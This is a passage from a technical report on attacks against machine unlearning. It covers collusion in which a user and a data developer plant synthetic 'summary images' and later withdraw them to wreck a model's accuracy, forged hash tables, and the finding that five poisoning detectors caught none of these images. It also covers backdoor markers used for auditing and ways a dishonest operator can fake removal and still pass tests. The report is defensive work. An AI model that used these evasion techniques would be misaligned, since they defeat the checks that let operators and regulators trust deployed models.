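In their own table, Ma and colleagues compare their attack with Hu and colleagues' altered requests and two older attacks, one that makes deletion slower and one that causes errors on chosen images. They compare what the attacker knows about the training procedure, whether the attacker needs the model's internals, which kinds of unlearning are vulnerable, and whether the attacker alters the data. The table correctly shows the main strengths of their attack, which needs no knowledge of the model and no altered images.

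The omissions from Ma and colleagues' table make their attack look easier than it is. The table has no column for access to the training dataset, although Hu and colleagues' earlier table does. Ma and colleagues' strongest scenario needs the whole dataset, so it would compare worst in that column. Their table also leaves out who has to cooperate and when the attacker must act. Including those columns would show that their attack is not easier in every respect, because the user has to plan ahead and get images into the training set, whereas Hu and colleagues' user can decide to attack long after contributing in good faith.

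Ma and colleagues also object that Hu and colleagues' attack needs 2,000 images, half of the training images in a class. That is the largest number Hu and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, and their smallest request there, for 400 images, also worked but did less damage.

### When the developer's help matters

Collusion over data is the stronger threat when the operator has already blocked the direct attacks. Suppose the operator checks requests against an honest table of cryptographic hashes, reveals little about the model, and uses approximate unlearning without repairing the model afterwards. Altered images would fail the check, so a user who wants to lower accuracy would have to prepare truthful images in advance. If every contribution is small, the developer's data could then increase the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 by 8 to 20 points, judging by the earlier comparison with an attacker who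 knows 2% of the data. For a user who already has a tenth of the data, the increase would usually be only a few points.

A developer that also enters false fingerprints in the hash table is more worrying than one that only shares data, because the false entries allow attacks that the check had blocked. Those attacks caused the largest losses in *Unlearn and Burn*. The combined attack would need an accepted request and a copy of the model or a good substitute, and a developer that trained the model and prepared the table could provide both. It has not been tested as a whole, but each part has a clear purpose. The operator can prevent the false entries by preparing the table itself.

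In other cases, collusion adds little or nothing. A user who can query the model can already attack a service that accepts altered images. The backdoor in *ReVeil* needs only the attacker's own data, and an operator can skip removals without anyone's help. Exact retraining should also remove most of the value of summary images, however much data the user saw when making them.

Assuming full knowledge is still useful for testing, even where collusion is unlikely. A user who knows more can always ignore the extra knowledge, so the best attack available to that user is at least as damaging as the best attack available to someone who knows less. If $\mathcal{A}(k)$ is the set of attacks possible with a share $k$ of the training data, and $d(a)$ is the damage from attack $a$, then for a user who can see everything in the smaller share and more,

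$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}(k)} d(a)\le \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}(1)} d(a)$$

A defence that withstands the best attack with full knowledge also withstands any attack based on a partial leak, so the assessor doesn't have to estimate how likely a leak is or how much it would reveal.

The inequality applies to the best possible attack, though, and the attack used in a test may not be the best. Summary images made from all the data are not guaranteed to do the most harm, and in one of Ma and colleagues' 16 comparisons they did slightly less harm than images made from a tenth of the data. Testing an attacker who knows all the data also doesn't measure the effect of access to the model or control of the hash table, which need separate tests.

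The assessor can first test the service against an attacker who has summaries of the full training set. If the service withstands the attack, a few tests with smaller shares of the data are enough. If it fails, the assessor can repeat the test with the largest share a user could get without the developer. If the attack still works, there is reason to spend money on replacing the unlearning method, and if it doesn't, on controlling the developer.

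## Screening deletion requests before and after they are carried out

Screening matters most when a service responds to deletion requests by unlearning, which changes its trained model. An operator can instead stop using the person's data from now on, leave past data out of the next version's training, or filter what the current model shows to users. Of these four responses, only unlearning exposes the deployed model to the attack with summary images.

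| Response to the request | What happens to the deployed model | Likely effect of withdrawing summary images |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the person's future data | Nothing | None |
| Filter outputs | The parameters stay the same | None on the model, though a crude filter may block useful answers |
| Retrain later without the data | A newly trained model replaces it | Little, because the other contributions still teach the same things |
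| Approximate unlearning | The operator adjusts its parameters | Possibly a large loss of accuracy |

It isn't clear how many deployed services belong in the last row. As evidence of demand for deletion, Ma and colleagues cite the millions of requests Google Search received over five years to remove links from its results, but removing a link is closer to filtering than to unlearning. A promise to delete "your data" may cover only the stored files, so an assessor should ask the operator for its written procedure and the record of one real deletion, including the model version before and after it.

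A pending change to EU law could make filtering more attractive. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, includes an exception for sensitive data, such as health records, that end up in an AI model unintentionally. If removing the data would be impossible or would take disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model, the company could instead prevent the model from using or revealing them in its outputs. The exception would not help a hospital service that deliberately trains on patients' scans, because it does not cover sensitive data that the model needs.

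### Who is asking, and whose data they are

Before unlearning any data, an operator should confirm that the person asking contributed it. A hash check alone cannot do this, because a match shows that an image was in the training set but not who sent it. If the developer leaks the training set, a user could upload other people's photographs, all of which would match, and request the removal of those whose deletion would do the most damage. The operator can prevent this by storing the contributor's account with each hash and accepting requests only from that account.

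Ownership checks do not help against someone who misuses their own data. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (Quan and Montana, 2026) shows this for a system in which clients keep their own data and send only numerical summaries to a server. After each change, the server sends everyone an updated classifier. A malicious client can make a series of known changes and work out the server's hidden totals from how the classifier responds. If it does this before and after another client's deletion, it can subtract one result from the other to recover a summary of the deleted data, then resubmit that summary to undo the deletion.

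Ownership checks would stop invented contributions and the unauthorised resubmission, but they would not stop the client from learning through valid additions of its own data. A detector for unusually large changes easily caught the invented contributions, but most individual additions built from the attacker's own examples resembled honest batches. Quan and Montana therefore suggest limiting what the server reveals, for example by sending updates less often or adding noise to them.

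### Why the hash check lets the request through

The collusion request passes the hash check because the user later uploads the same summary image files that were in the training set when the developer computed the fingerprints.

Ma and colleagues mention designs that avoid uploads. The user sends only an index, a number identifying a stored record, and the operator retrieves its own copy. This prevents anyone from putting an altered image in the request, but the operator has to keep the training data or have reliable access to them. Summary images would still get through, because the stored copies are themselves harmful.

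For language models, *From Anchors to Supervision* goes further with the name-only requests mentioned earlier. When a user asks the provider to forget a singer, for example, its method, called MAGE, builds the deletion set in four steps:

1. The provider asks the model about the singer many times and notes which people, songs and other items keep coming up.
2. It asks again about the items that appeared most often, and builds a map of what the model associates with the singer.
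3. It turns these associations into questions and answers about the singer, which become the material to forget.
4. It writes a second set of questions about related people, to help the unlearning method preserve knowledge of them.

A provider can take deletion requests as names and generate the text for the unlearning update itself. This should block an attack in which a user contributes condensed text and later withdraws it, because the update never uses the user's records. It also makes requests easier to review, since a name is easier to read than a long file. But the provider still needs to decide who may ask for a name to be forgotten.

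Unlearning with MAGE can still damage knowledge that the model is supposed to keep. In one test on questions about famous people, an unlearning method called NPO lowered the score on material to be forgotten from 0.68 to 0.33. It also lowered the score on related people, which was supposed to stay high, from 0.69 to 0.40, and the score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, from 0.41 to 0.17. Deletion text prepared by another method using outside sources left the TriviaQA score at 0.41 but removed much less, with the score on material to be forgotten at 0.64. A provider that writes its own deletion sets therefore still needs to test the model after unlearning.

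### Why poisoning detectors miss the images

An operator might use software that detects poisoned data to screen for the summary images before training. Ma and colleagues tested five such detectors on these images and on images from three conventional backdoor attacks, BadNets, Blend and LC. The figures are the percentage of attack images in CIFAR-10 that each detector found.

| Detector | BadNets | Blend | LC | Summary images |
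|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signature | 100 | 96.5 | 57.5 | 0 |
| SPECTRE | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 0 |
| Strip | 100 | 89.2 | 99 | 0 |
| Scan | 100 | 96.8 | 97.8 | 0 |
| CT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

CT also found none of the summary images on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. In one passage, Ma and colleagues write that CT missed "most" of them, but their table shows a detection rate of zero on all three datasets.

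The detectors check for signs that summary images don't have. Spectral Signature and SPECTRE examine the features a network computes for each image and flag images that stand apart from the rest of their class. Backdoor images stand apart, but the attacker makes summary images by matching the average features of the class. Strip lays other pictures over an image and checks whether the model's prediction stays suspiciously certain, as it does when a hidden trigger determines the answer, but summary images contain no trigger. CT trains a model with partly random labels to expose poisoned examples, but summary images are correctly labeled, so there is nothing to expose.

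These results rule out five existing tools, but they don't show that the images are undetectable. None of these tools checks whether an image is synthetic, and Ma and colleagues did not test human reviewers.

An operator may also be able to detect the summary images as a group, because their average is too close to the class average. If a feature has standard deviation $s$ within a class, the average over ten randomly chosen dog photographs would typically differ from the class average by $s/\sqrt{10}$, or about $0.32s$. Ten photographs of one person's dog would probably differ by more. Ten summary images should come much closer, because the attacker optimised them to match the class average. The operator could compare each contributor's average with the class average, using features from several random networks. This test is untried, and a colluding user could weaken it by splitting the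 images between accounts or mixing them with ordinary photographs.

### Limits on grouped requests

On CIFAR-10, the attack needed 100 images from one user or a small group. An operator can limit how many items one account may contribute, or require a review when an account asks to withdraw more than a set number. Limiting contributions is the stronger control because it works before the harmful images enter the training set and does not restrict anyone's right to erasure.

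A hundred images from one account should attract attention on a service where most people send one photograph, but will not where hospitals send thousands of scans each. Limits per account do nothing against a user with a hundred accounts, so the operator should look for deletion requests that arrive close together and concern data submitted around the same time.

Large requests should trigger further tests rather than automatic refusal. The operator should also track the combined effect of small requests by comparing the current model with the last fully trained one. If ten requests each lowered accuracy by two points, an alarm based only on comparison with the previous version would never go off.

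### Trying the removal on a copy

The operator can run the unlearning method on a copy of the model while the original stays online. The operator replaces the original only if the changed copy passes its tests, so customers never use a copy that fails. This takes few extra resources compared with retraining, because approximate unlearning is fast and the operator stores only one extra model.

Ma and colleagues suggest alerting an administrator during unlearning when an item takes much more computation to remove than others do, or when the model's loss on that item changes much more. They base this on their finding that summary images needed larger alterations than ordinary ones under the first-order method.

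The effort needed to remove images would be hard to use as a warning sign in practice. Ma and colleagues measured it using a second model trained without the images, and an operator able to train one for every request would not need approximate unlearning. Some methods also offer no useful measure of effort, such as amnesiac unlearning, which subtracts the logged changes whatever the images contain. Unusual images from honest contributors may also take a lot of effort to remove. If only one contributor sent pictures of a rare breed, the model's loss on those pictures could rise a lot once it had forgotten them, because nothing else in the training set resembles them. Ma and colleagues give no threshold for the alert and do not measure how often data from honest contributors would trigger it.

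In their other, simpler proposal, the operator keeps a set of labelled images that the model has never trained on, measures accuracy on them before and after the removal, and raises an alarm if accuracy falls too far. The operator should collect these images itself, since a dishonest developer could otherwise hand over a set chosen to hide the damage.

### An alarm at ten points

Ma and colleagues' figures show how the alarm would have worked if it went off whenever a deletion lowered accuracy by ten percentage points or more.

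| Deletion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary images, amnesiac | 89.5% | 86.0% | 3.5 | Correctly silent |
| CIFAR-10, full-knowledge attack, negative gradient | 89.5% | 69.8% | 19.7 | Correct alarm |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary images, amnesiac | 64.4% | 47.4% | 17.0 | False alarm |
| Tiny-ImageNet classes, attack without training data, first-order | 77.7% | 69.0% | 8.7 | Missed attack |

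The rule works well on CIFAR-10. In the experiment with full knowledge, ordinary deletions caused a drop of at most 3.5 points, while attacks caused a drop of about 20 or more. The gap was narrower in the tests with partial knowledge, where one ordinary deletion caused a drop of 5.9 points and the weakest attack, by a user who knew 2% of the data, caused a drop of 12.1.

Across three scenarios, Ma and colleagues report 84 malicious deletions, each with a matching deletion of ordinary images. The ten-point rule catches 79 of the attacks and misses five, all on Tiny-ImageNet by users with no access to the training data. It also wrongly flags seven of the 84 ordinary deletions, and all seven used amnesiac unlearning.

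A separate threshold for each unlearning method would have worked better. Under the three methods other than amnesiac unlearning, no ordinary deletion caused a drop of more than 3.7 points and no attack caused a drop of less than 8.6, so a six-point threshold would have separated the two without error in these results. But a good threshold is easy to choose after seeing the results, and the Tiny-ImageNet figures are imprecise. For amnesiac unlearning, no single threshold would work on every dataset, because one ordinary deletion on CIFAR-100 caused a drop of 20.5 points, while one attack on MNIST-M caused a drop of only 16.1.

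The operator can set its own threshold by deleting random sets of ordinary images from other copies of the model, each set containing as many images as the request. On CIFAR-100, this would show that a model normally loses about 17 points of accuracy after amnesiac unlearning, so a request that removes 61 points is far outside the normal range. A 17-point loss doesn't suggest malice, but it is still serious, and the operator shouldn't put either model online. The operator should therefore judge separately whether the new model is good enough to use and whether the request had an unusual effect.

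Overall accuracy can also hide damage to a single class. Hu and colleagues' request with 400 altered aeroplane pictures would not have set off the alarm, although it ruined the model's accuracy on aeroplanes. The operator should measure accuracy separately for each class, with enough images in each to limit random error. With 100 images in a class and accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. Testing each class would still miss a backdoor that a deletion exposes.

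### Retraining when the test fails

If the copy fails the test, the operator can retrain without the data in the request. This removes the images and should leave accuracy almost unchanged. The operator does not need to know whether the user meant harm, and an honest user still gets the deletion.

If the operator retrains the model whenever a request sets off the alarm, an attacker can use harmful requests to run up costs instead of causing errors. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a year, ten of them malicious, and the alarm catches all ten but also flags 1% of honest requests, for a total of about 110 alarms. Retraining after each one could be ruinously expensive for a large model, but retraining once a month to handle all the flagged requests together would take only 12 runs a year. SISA, which retrains only the affected part of the model, could reduce the cost further.

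Waiting for the monthly run may comply with the law. Article 12 of the GDPR gives a company one month to tell the person what it has done about a request, and up to two more if the number or complexity of requests makes this necessary. It also requires action without undue delay, so the company should first confirm with a lawyer that its schedule is acceptable.

In the same example, only ten of the 110 alarms would come from a malicious user, even though the alarm is right about 99% of honest requests. If the operator refused every request that raised an alarm, most of the refused requests would be honest.

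### When an operator may refuse

A harmful effect on the model does not by itself cancel a person's right to erasure. Article 17 of the GDPR grants that right on several grounds, including the withdrawal of consent where the company has no other legal basis for using the data. The exceptions cover matters such as freedom of expression, legal claims, and research that erasure would seriously impair. The operator of a research model might try to use the research exception, but no exception covers damage to a commercial product.

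Article 12(5) also lets a company charge a fee for requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive, or refuse to act on them. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on when a first request can count as excessive. A man in Austria had subscribed to a German optician's newsletter and asked thirteen days later to see the data the company held about him. The company refused, arguing that he did this systematically to obtain compensation, and he claimed at least €1,000.

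The judges held that even a first request can be excessive if the person makes it with an abusive intention, such as artificially creating the conditions for a compensation claim. But the company must demonstrate that intention from all the circumstances, and may rely on this exception only in unusual cases. The CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), lists relevant circumstances, including whether the person had to provide the data, why they provided it, how much time passed before the request, and their behavior.

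The case concerned access to data, but Article 12(5) also covers erasure, and the reasoning seems to fit collusion quite well, because the colluding user volunteers images only to withdraw them later and cause damage. This purpose is difficult to prove, though messages between the user and the developer, a payment, or evidence that the images derive from other people's data would help. A fall in accuracy would be much weaker evidence, because honest requests can also cause one and the operator chose the unlearning method.

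Faegre Drinker's *Court of Justice of the European Union Rules That a First Data* (2026) warns companies not to treat the judgment as permission to refuse requests that are merely difficult. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that the optician had an unusual amount of public information about the man's conduct, which other companies are unlikely to have. An operator that refuses wrongly may also have to pay compensation, though the CJEU held that people cannot receive it for damage mainly caused by their own conduct.

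An operator might instead argue that Article 17 doesn't apply to the images, because the right covers personal data about the person who asks, and a synthetic picture of a dog seems to reveal nothing about the user who sent it. The argument is weaker if the operator stores the picture with the user's name and account. Synthetic faces would raise harder questions because they derive from other people's photographs. The operator may also have promised in its terms to delete any contribution on request. It would first have to discover that the images were synthetic, which none of the five detectors could do.

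The rules may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other laws. Its change to Article 12(5) targeted abusive access requests and would have made it easier for companies to show that a request was excessive. The digital rights organisation EDRi (2026) objected that companies could claim abuse to refuse or delay requests that help people uncover discrimination and unlawful use of their data.

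The June draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, refers more generally to requests under the GDPR. It would treat a request as excessive if the company, which would still bear the burden of proof, can demonstrate an abusive intention. One of its examples is a large number of similar requests made only to harm the company. This example is closer to the attack than the optician's case, although a colluding user might need only one request.

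None of this was law in early December 2026. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). That was four months after that draft, so the wording may have changed. Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), which should happen in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the rules change, an operator that suspects collusion but cannot prove it would do better to grant the request by retraining than to refuse it.

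## Testing from outside whether the data were removed

A removal audit can test if deleted data still influence a model, whether the operator retrained from scratch or adjusted the existing model. It can expose an operator that didn't remove the data, but it offers little protection against collusion, because the colluding user wants the deletion to happen.

### Removal and harm are separate questions

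An auditor needs to check whether the data's influence is gone and, separately, whether removing it harmed the model. Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures show that the answers can differ for a request to delete 100 summary images.

| Operator's response | Do the images still influence the model? | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Yes | 89.5% |
| Retrains without them | No | About 89.7% |
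| Uses amnesiac unlearning | Little or not at all | 10.3% |

An alarm based on accuracy would not detect the operator that did nothing. The ruined model would pass even a perfect audit of removal, because the request was truthful and the operator did remove the images.

*Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (2024) scores a model by how well an adversary can use it to identify which samples were deleted. By construction, the adversary's success against a retrained model is exactly zero. This is a sensible but narrow test of removal, because a model that guessed at random would also give the adversary no information about the deleted samples.

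A stricter audit could compare the unlearned model with a retrained one, which would make the damage obvious. But the operator would need to have the retrained model, and could deploy that one instead.

According to Tang and colleagues, an audit can detect removal that goes slightly too far as easily as removal that stops slightly short, but a test that measures only the size of the difference cannot tell the two apart. When removal goes much too far, the model's outputs approach random guesses, and both the audit and membership inference attacks stop working.

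### Markers that users plant in advance

*Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) proposes a test that users can run themselves. Before contributing pictures, a user secretly chooses a small pattern of pixels and a label, adds the pattern to some of the pictures, and gives those pictures the chosen label. The trained model then gives that label whenever the pattern appears. This is a backdoor, used here for a benign purpose. After requesting deletion, the user sends the model new pictures with the pattern. If the model still gives the chosen label, the operator probably didn't remove the data.

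The test needs few queries. Suppose pictures with the pattern get the chosen label 80% of the time while the marker is in the model and 10% once it is gone. The user accuses the operator if at least half the queries return the label. With 10 queries, the user would wrongly accuse an honest operator 0.16% of the time and miss a dishonest one 0.64% of the time. With 30 queries, those rates fall to about 4 in 100 million and 1 in 20,000.

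Sommer and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets and one of news text. When 5% of users marked half their data and each sent 30 queries, both error rates were below 0.1%. A backdoor defence on the server weakened the markers, but not enough to defeat the test. The method requires each participating user to have enough data to mark, so someone who sent a single photograph could not use it. The operator must also be unable to tell which user is sending the queries.

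An operator that screens its training data might remove the markers, which build on the BadNets backdoor. The five detectors that missed Ma and colleagues' summary images caught every BadNets image, so the same screening could block an honest user's audit and let the attack through.

### When the user running the test is colluding

Only the user knows the pattern and the label, so everyone else has to rely on the user's report. A user colluding with the operator can falsely report that the data were removed, and the operator can show that report to a regulator. A user trying to harm an honest operator could contribute pictures with the same pattern from a second account. The model would then still respond to the pattern after the operator had deleted the first account's pictures, so the operator would seem not to have removed them.

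A user who colludes with the developer wants the summary images removed, and can truthfully report that the operator removed them. The report is useless as a defence because it doesn't show how much the removal reduced accuracy.

An independent auditor could contribute marked data through ordinary accounts, request their deletion and send the queries itself. The test would then no longer depend on a user's honesty, but it would still depend on the developer's. The developer sees all the training data and might recognise the markers, so if it colluded with the operator, it could tell the operator which requests to handle properly.

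### Turning a membership test into a bound on ε

Membership tests work without markers because a model is usually more confident about images it trained on than about similar images it has never seen. The better tests compare the model with many others. One of these, U-LiRA, is described by Tang and colleagues as estimating whether a model's response to an image is closer to the responses of models that trained on the image and then unlearned it, or to those of models that never trained on it.

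The error rates of such a test give a lower limit on the ε in the (ε, δ) standard for unlearning. Let $S$ be the set of models that the test flags as having once trained on the deleted data. The true positive rate, TPR, is the probability that it flags an unlearned model, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the probability that it flags a retrained one:

$$\mathrm{TPR}=\Pr[U(A(D),D,D_u)\in S],\qquad \mathrm{FPR}=\Pr[A(D\setminus D_u)\in S]$$

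The standard requires, for every possible $S$, that

$$\mathrm{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\delta$$

Subtracting δ, dividing by FPR and taking logarithms gives

$$\varepsilon\ \ge\ \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}$$

Suppose a test flags 30% of unlearned models and 1% of retrained ones, and δ is zero. Then ε is at least ln(0.30/0.01) = ln 30 ≈ 3.4. An operator that had claimed ε = 1 would be wrong, because if ε were 1, a test that flags 1% of retrained models could flag at most about 2.7% of unlearned ones.

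In practice the auditor has to estimate both rates from a limited number of models. If the 30% and 1% were estimated from 1,000 models of each kind, using the unfavourable ends of the 95% confidence intervals would lower the bound to about 2.7. With 100 of each, the bound would be about 1.4.

A high value of the bound refutes the claim that the data were removed, but a low value does not confirm it, because the test may have been poor. *SMI* (2026) calls the resulting false reassurance "illusory forgetting".

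A high value doesn't show what went wrong, either. If the unlearned models are no more accurate than chance while retrained ones are 90% accurate, a test based on accuracy will separate them almost perfectly, and the bound will be very large even if no trace of the deleted images is left. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) describes a general statistical method from Google Research for deciding whether two sets of observations come from different distributions. With this method, too, a significant difference between unlearned and retrained models could mean that too little was removed or too much.

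### Which methods pass

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, built an auditor that repeats the whole process of training and unlearning. It works as follows:

1. The auditor divides the data that might be deleted into batches and picks half of them at random.
2. It trains a model on the picked batches and the retained data, then unlearns the picked batches.
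3. It examines only the unlearned model and guesses which batches were in the training set. It may leave out batches it is unsure about.
4. It repeats this with new random choices and converts the average number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε.

The auditor first does at least 50 practice runs in which it knows the answer, to learn what to look for. The table gives the bounds for three methods that have no valid guarantee on these networks. Each bound holds with 95% confidence, for δ = 0. The data to delete were a random tenth of the images for CIFAR-100, and the lines of 33 out of 300 roles for Shakespeare's plays.

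| Method | CIFAR-100 | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retained data | 81.5 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent, then further training on the retained data | 79.5 | 0.2 |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 4.2 |

An ε of 80 allows the two probabilities in the standard to differ by a factor of more than $10^{34}$, so it guarantees nothing in practice. Gradient ascent looked nearly perfect on Shakespeare and very bad on CIFAR-100, so a pass on one task is weak evidence about another. The Hessian-based update has a certificate, but the proof assumes a convex loss, and neither network's loss is convex.

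Two methods whose certificates cover non-convex losses did much better. The bound for one of them, from earlier work by Koloskova and colleagues, was close to zero at every setting. Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe this as a sharp separation between certified and uncertified methods.

The contrast is less impressive than it looks. The bound for Koloskova and colleagues' method stayed near zero even when the target ε was 100,000, a level at which the certificate gives no guarantee, so the audit would probably have missed some bad removals too. The audit also used only six large batches, which leaves 20 possible answers. Under the paper's formula, even guessing all six correctly in all 100 runs would have given a bound of about 3.2, so the audit could not have produced a bound of 80. The results are consistent with the certificates, but the main evidence for the certificates is still their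 proofs.

*Auditing Machine Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten unlearning methods on six datasets, using a framework inspired by "proof of ignorance". The framework requires no retrained model for comparison, no large collection of practice models and no interference with the original training. It found that retraining and fine-tuning can remove data effectively. Methods that deliberately worsen the model's fit failed to remove the data and reduced the model's performance. Methods based on the Hessian, or on the related Fisher information matrix, also failed, even those formally certified.

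The two papers agree about the Hessian-based methods but reach different conclusions about certificates. Ye and colleagues conclude that a certified method can fail, while Sarmasarkar and colleagues conclude that certified methods pass as long as the assumptions of the proof hold. Both could be right if Ye and colleagues tested the certified methods on deep networks that don't meet the conditions of the methods' proofs. If those conditions did hold, either the test or the proof must be wrong. An assessor who is offered a certificate should therefore check whether its assumptions fit the deployed model before giving it any weight.

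The disagreement about fine-tuning is harder to explain. Ye and colleagues rate further training on the retained data as effective, but Sarmasarkar and colleagues' audit gave it bounds of 81.5 and 16.1. Part of the reason may be that the second test is more demanding. Its auditor knows the starting parameters and the order of the training data, and combines thousands of small clues that might each be useless to an ordinary attacker.

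Conflicts between verification criteria aren't unusual. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* cites a case in which a model passed one criterion and failed another, and warns that a provider could publish only the favourable result. An assessor can limit this selective reporting by fixing the test and its threshold in advance, then checking that the original model fails and a model retrained without the data passes.

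### Why the finished parameters cannot prove removal

Even an auditor with full access to the parameters could not prove that the operator had removed the data. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that different training sets can produce the same parameters.

Each training step uses the average gradient of a batch. If a model has one parameter and a batch contains two images with gradients 2 and 4, the average is 3. Another pair with gradients 1 and 5 has the same average and would produce the same update. If the deleted photograph was in the first pair, someone could attribute the step to the second pair instead. Repeating this at every step gives a training history that leaves out the photograph and ends at the same model. In a real network the averages match only approximately, but Thudi and colleagues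 show that two datasets with no records in common can lead to arbitrarily close parameters, which on a computer with finite precision means identical ones.

An operator could therefore leave the model unchanged and claim that it was trained without the photograph, and no one could disprove the claim by inspecting the parameters. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only at the level of the algorithm. An operator can offer auditors only evidence that it ran a particular procedure, designed so that outsiders can check it.

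Statistical audits still have some use. Sarmasarkar and colleagues' auditor runs the training and unlearning programs many times, so it tests the procedure rather than one finished set of parameters. But a good result shows only that the procedure can work. Showing that the operator ran it on a particular request requires records or cryptographic proofs, and a developer that keeps the records could falsify them.

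### Comparing the model's internal representations

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) found in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that dishonest providers can pass some tests based only on a model's outputs without removing what the model learned. They propose comparing the original and unlearned models' internal representations (the lists of numbers a network computes before producing its answer).

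Their method, called RUV, measures four changes for each deleted image:

- which units in the network respond most strongly to it
- how far its representation has moved
- whether its nearest neighbours among a set of reference images are still the same
- whether it still lies as close to images with the same label

RUV makes the same measurements on retained images and looks for changes concentrated on the deleted ones. At least two of the four measurements must exceed what randomly regrouping the images would produce. In the main experiments, RUV was right 98.9% of the time when the request covered a whole class and 94.9% when it covered individual images. It also rejected more than 99% of the models prepared to deceive output tests.

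The auditor needs a good deal of access. It must have access to both models and to as many retained training images as there are deleted ones, but it doesn't need parameters, gradients or training logs. Zhou and colleagues assume that the system returns accurate representations, and they do not explain how to confirm that the model under test is the one customers use.

RUV might also misjudge the removal of summary images. It measures the change in the deleted images and subtracts the change in retained images, which come from the same class when the request concerns individual images. If deleting ten summary images of dogs ruins the model's representation of all dogs, the retained dog images could change as much as the deleted ones. RUV could then conclude that no targeted removal had happened, even though the operator had removed the images. Nobody appears to have tested this. RUV's main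 experiments on individual images deleted 10% of them, compared with 0.2% in Ma and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10.

### What an audit reveals about everyone else

Audits by query also put privacy at risk. Tang and colleagues analyse an auditor who follows the rules but tries to learn about the people whose data stay in the model. They prove that for convex models, a general audit that can detect incomplete removal must also reveal something about whose data were retained.

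The proof compares two effects on the model's answer to a query. One is the difference between complete and incomplete removal. The other is the difference between a model that trained on a particular retained record and one that did not. Let $n$ be the number of training records and η the share of the unlearning update that the operator carried out, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Apart from small errors, the effects are

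$$-\frac{1-\eta}{n}\langle h,G\rangle\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\frac{1}{n}\langle h,g\rangle$$

Here $h$ describes how the answer responds to changes in the parameters, $G$ is the sum of the gradients of the deleted data, and $g$ is the gradient of the retained record. The angle brackets measure how closely two vectors align, after an adjustment for the curvature of the loss. The auditor chooses only the query, and therefore only $h$. If $g$ were a fifth of $G$ and the operator had done nothing, every query would carry a membership signal one fifth as large as the signal of incomplete removal, so the auditor could not collect either signal alone.

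Let α be the chance that the audit passes an incomplete removal and α′ the chance that it fails an honest one. The auditor's advantage over guessing whether the record was in the training set, β, runs from 0 for no advantage to 1 for certainty. With many training records and a fixed number of noisy answers, it satisfies, up to a vanishing error,

$$\beta\ \ge\ \min(\kappa,1)\,(1-\alpha-\alpha')$$

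where κ is the ratio between the two signals for a record whose gradient is at least partly aligned with those of the deleted data. In experiments on a small artificial dataset, κ was at least about 0.2 for the most exposed record when the deletion covered up to a tenth of the data. With both error rates at 5%, the advantage on that record would be at least 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Most records were much less exposed, and larger deletions gave away less about any one of them.

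Adding noise to the answers hides both signals, but making more queries recovers both. An auditor could in principle choose queries that reveal nothing about the retained records, but it would already have to know those records to find such queries.

The proof doesn't cover deep networks, but Tang and colleagues saw the same trade-off in tests with networks trained on purchase records and on CIFAR-10. The leak was larger when all the deleted images came from one class. It may also be larger in audits of summary images, since each summary image resembles much of its class, but they did not test that case. Information can also leak without an audit. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues show in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* that even perfect retraining can endanger the privacy of people whose data remain.

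It can be inferred from these results that an auditor may become another source of the knowledge a colluding user wants. The risk from queries alone is probably small, because a membership test can confirm that an image was in the training set only if the auditor already has the image. The test would mainly help a user identify which images in a public collection were used for training. But an auditor that receives retained images, as RUV requires, could pass on the images themselves.

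Information that an auditor passes to the user after training, like a late leak from the developer, helps the user only if the service later retrains on much of the same data and still accepts contributions. If the service does both, the assessor's form should include a coalition of user and auditor. Under the user's knowledge, the assessor should enter the share of retained data that the auditor sees.

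## Records and proofs that hold when two parties cooperate

In Ma and colleagues' scenario, the operator has the developer write a hash table and then checks deletion requests against it, even though the developer may be selling contributors' data. Cryptographic commitments can remove these records from the developer's control.

### Fixing the records before training

A commitment works like a sealed envelope. It fixes a value now without revealing it, and lets its owner prove later what the value was. For training data, the steps could be:

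1. Before training, a contributor chooses a long random number $r$, joins it to her photograph $x$ and computes the fingerprint $c = H(x \,\|\, r)$, where $H$ is a cryptographic hash function.
2. She sends $c$ to a custodian who is independent of the developer. The custodian stores it with her account and the date.
3. When submissions close, the custodian links all $N$ fingerprints in a chain, $h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, c_i)$, and publishes the last value, $h_N$.
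4. When she asks for deletion, she presents $x$ and $r$. The operator recomputes $c$, finds it under her account and confirms that the stored fingerprints still lead to $h_N$.

*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) requires a commitment to be binding, so that nobody can open it to a different value, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the value inside. The random number makes the commitment hiding. Without it, anyone with a leaked table and a copy of a photograph could compute the photograph's fingerprint and look it up to learn whether the photograph was in the training set.

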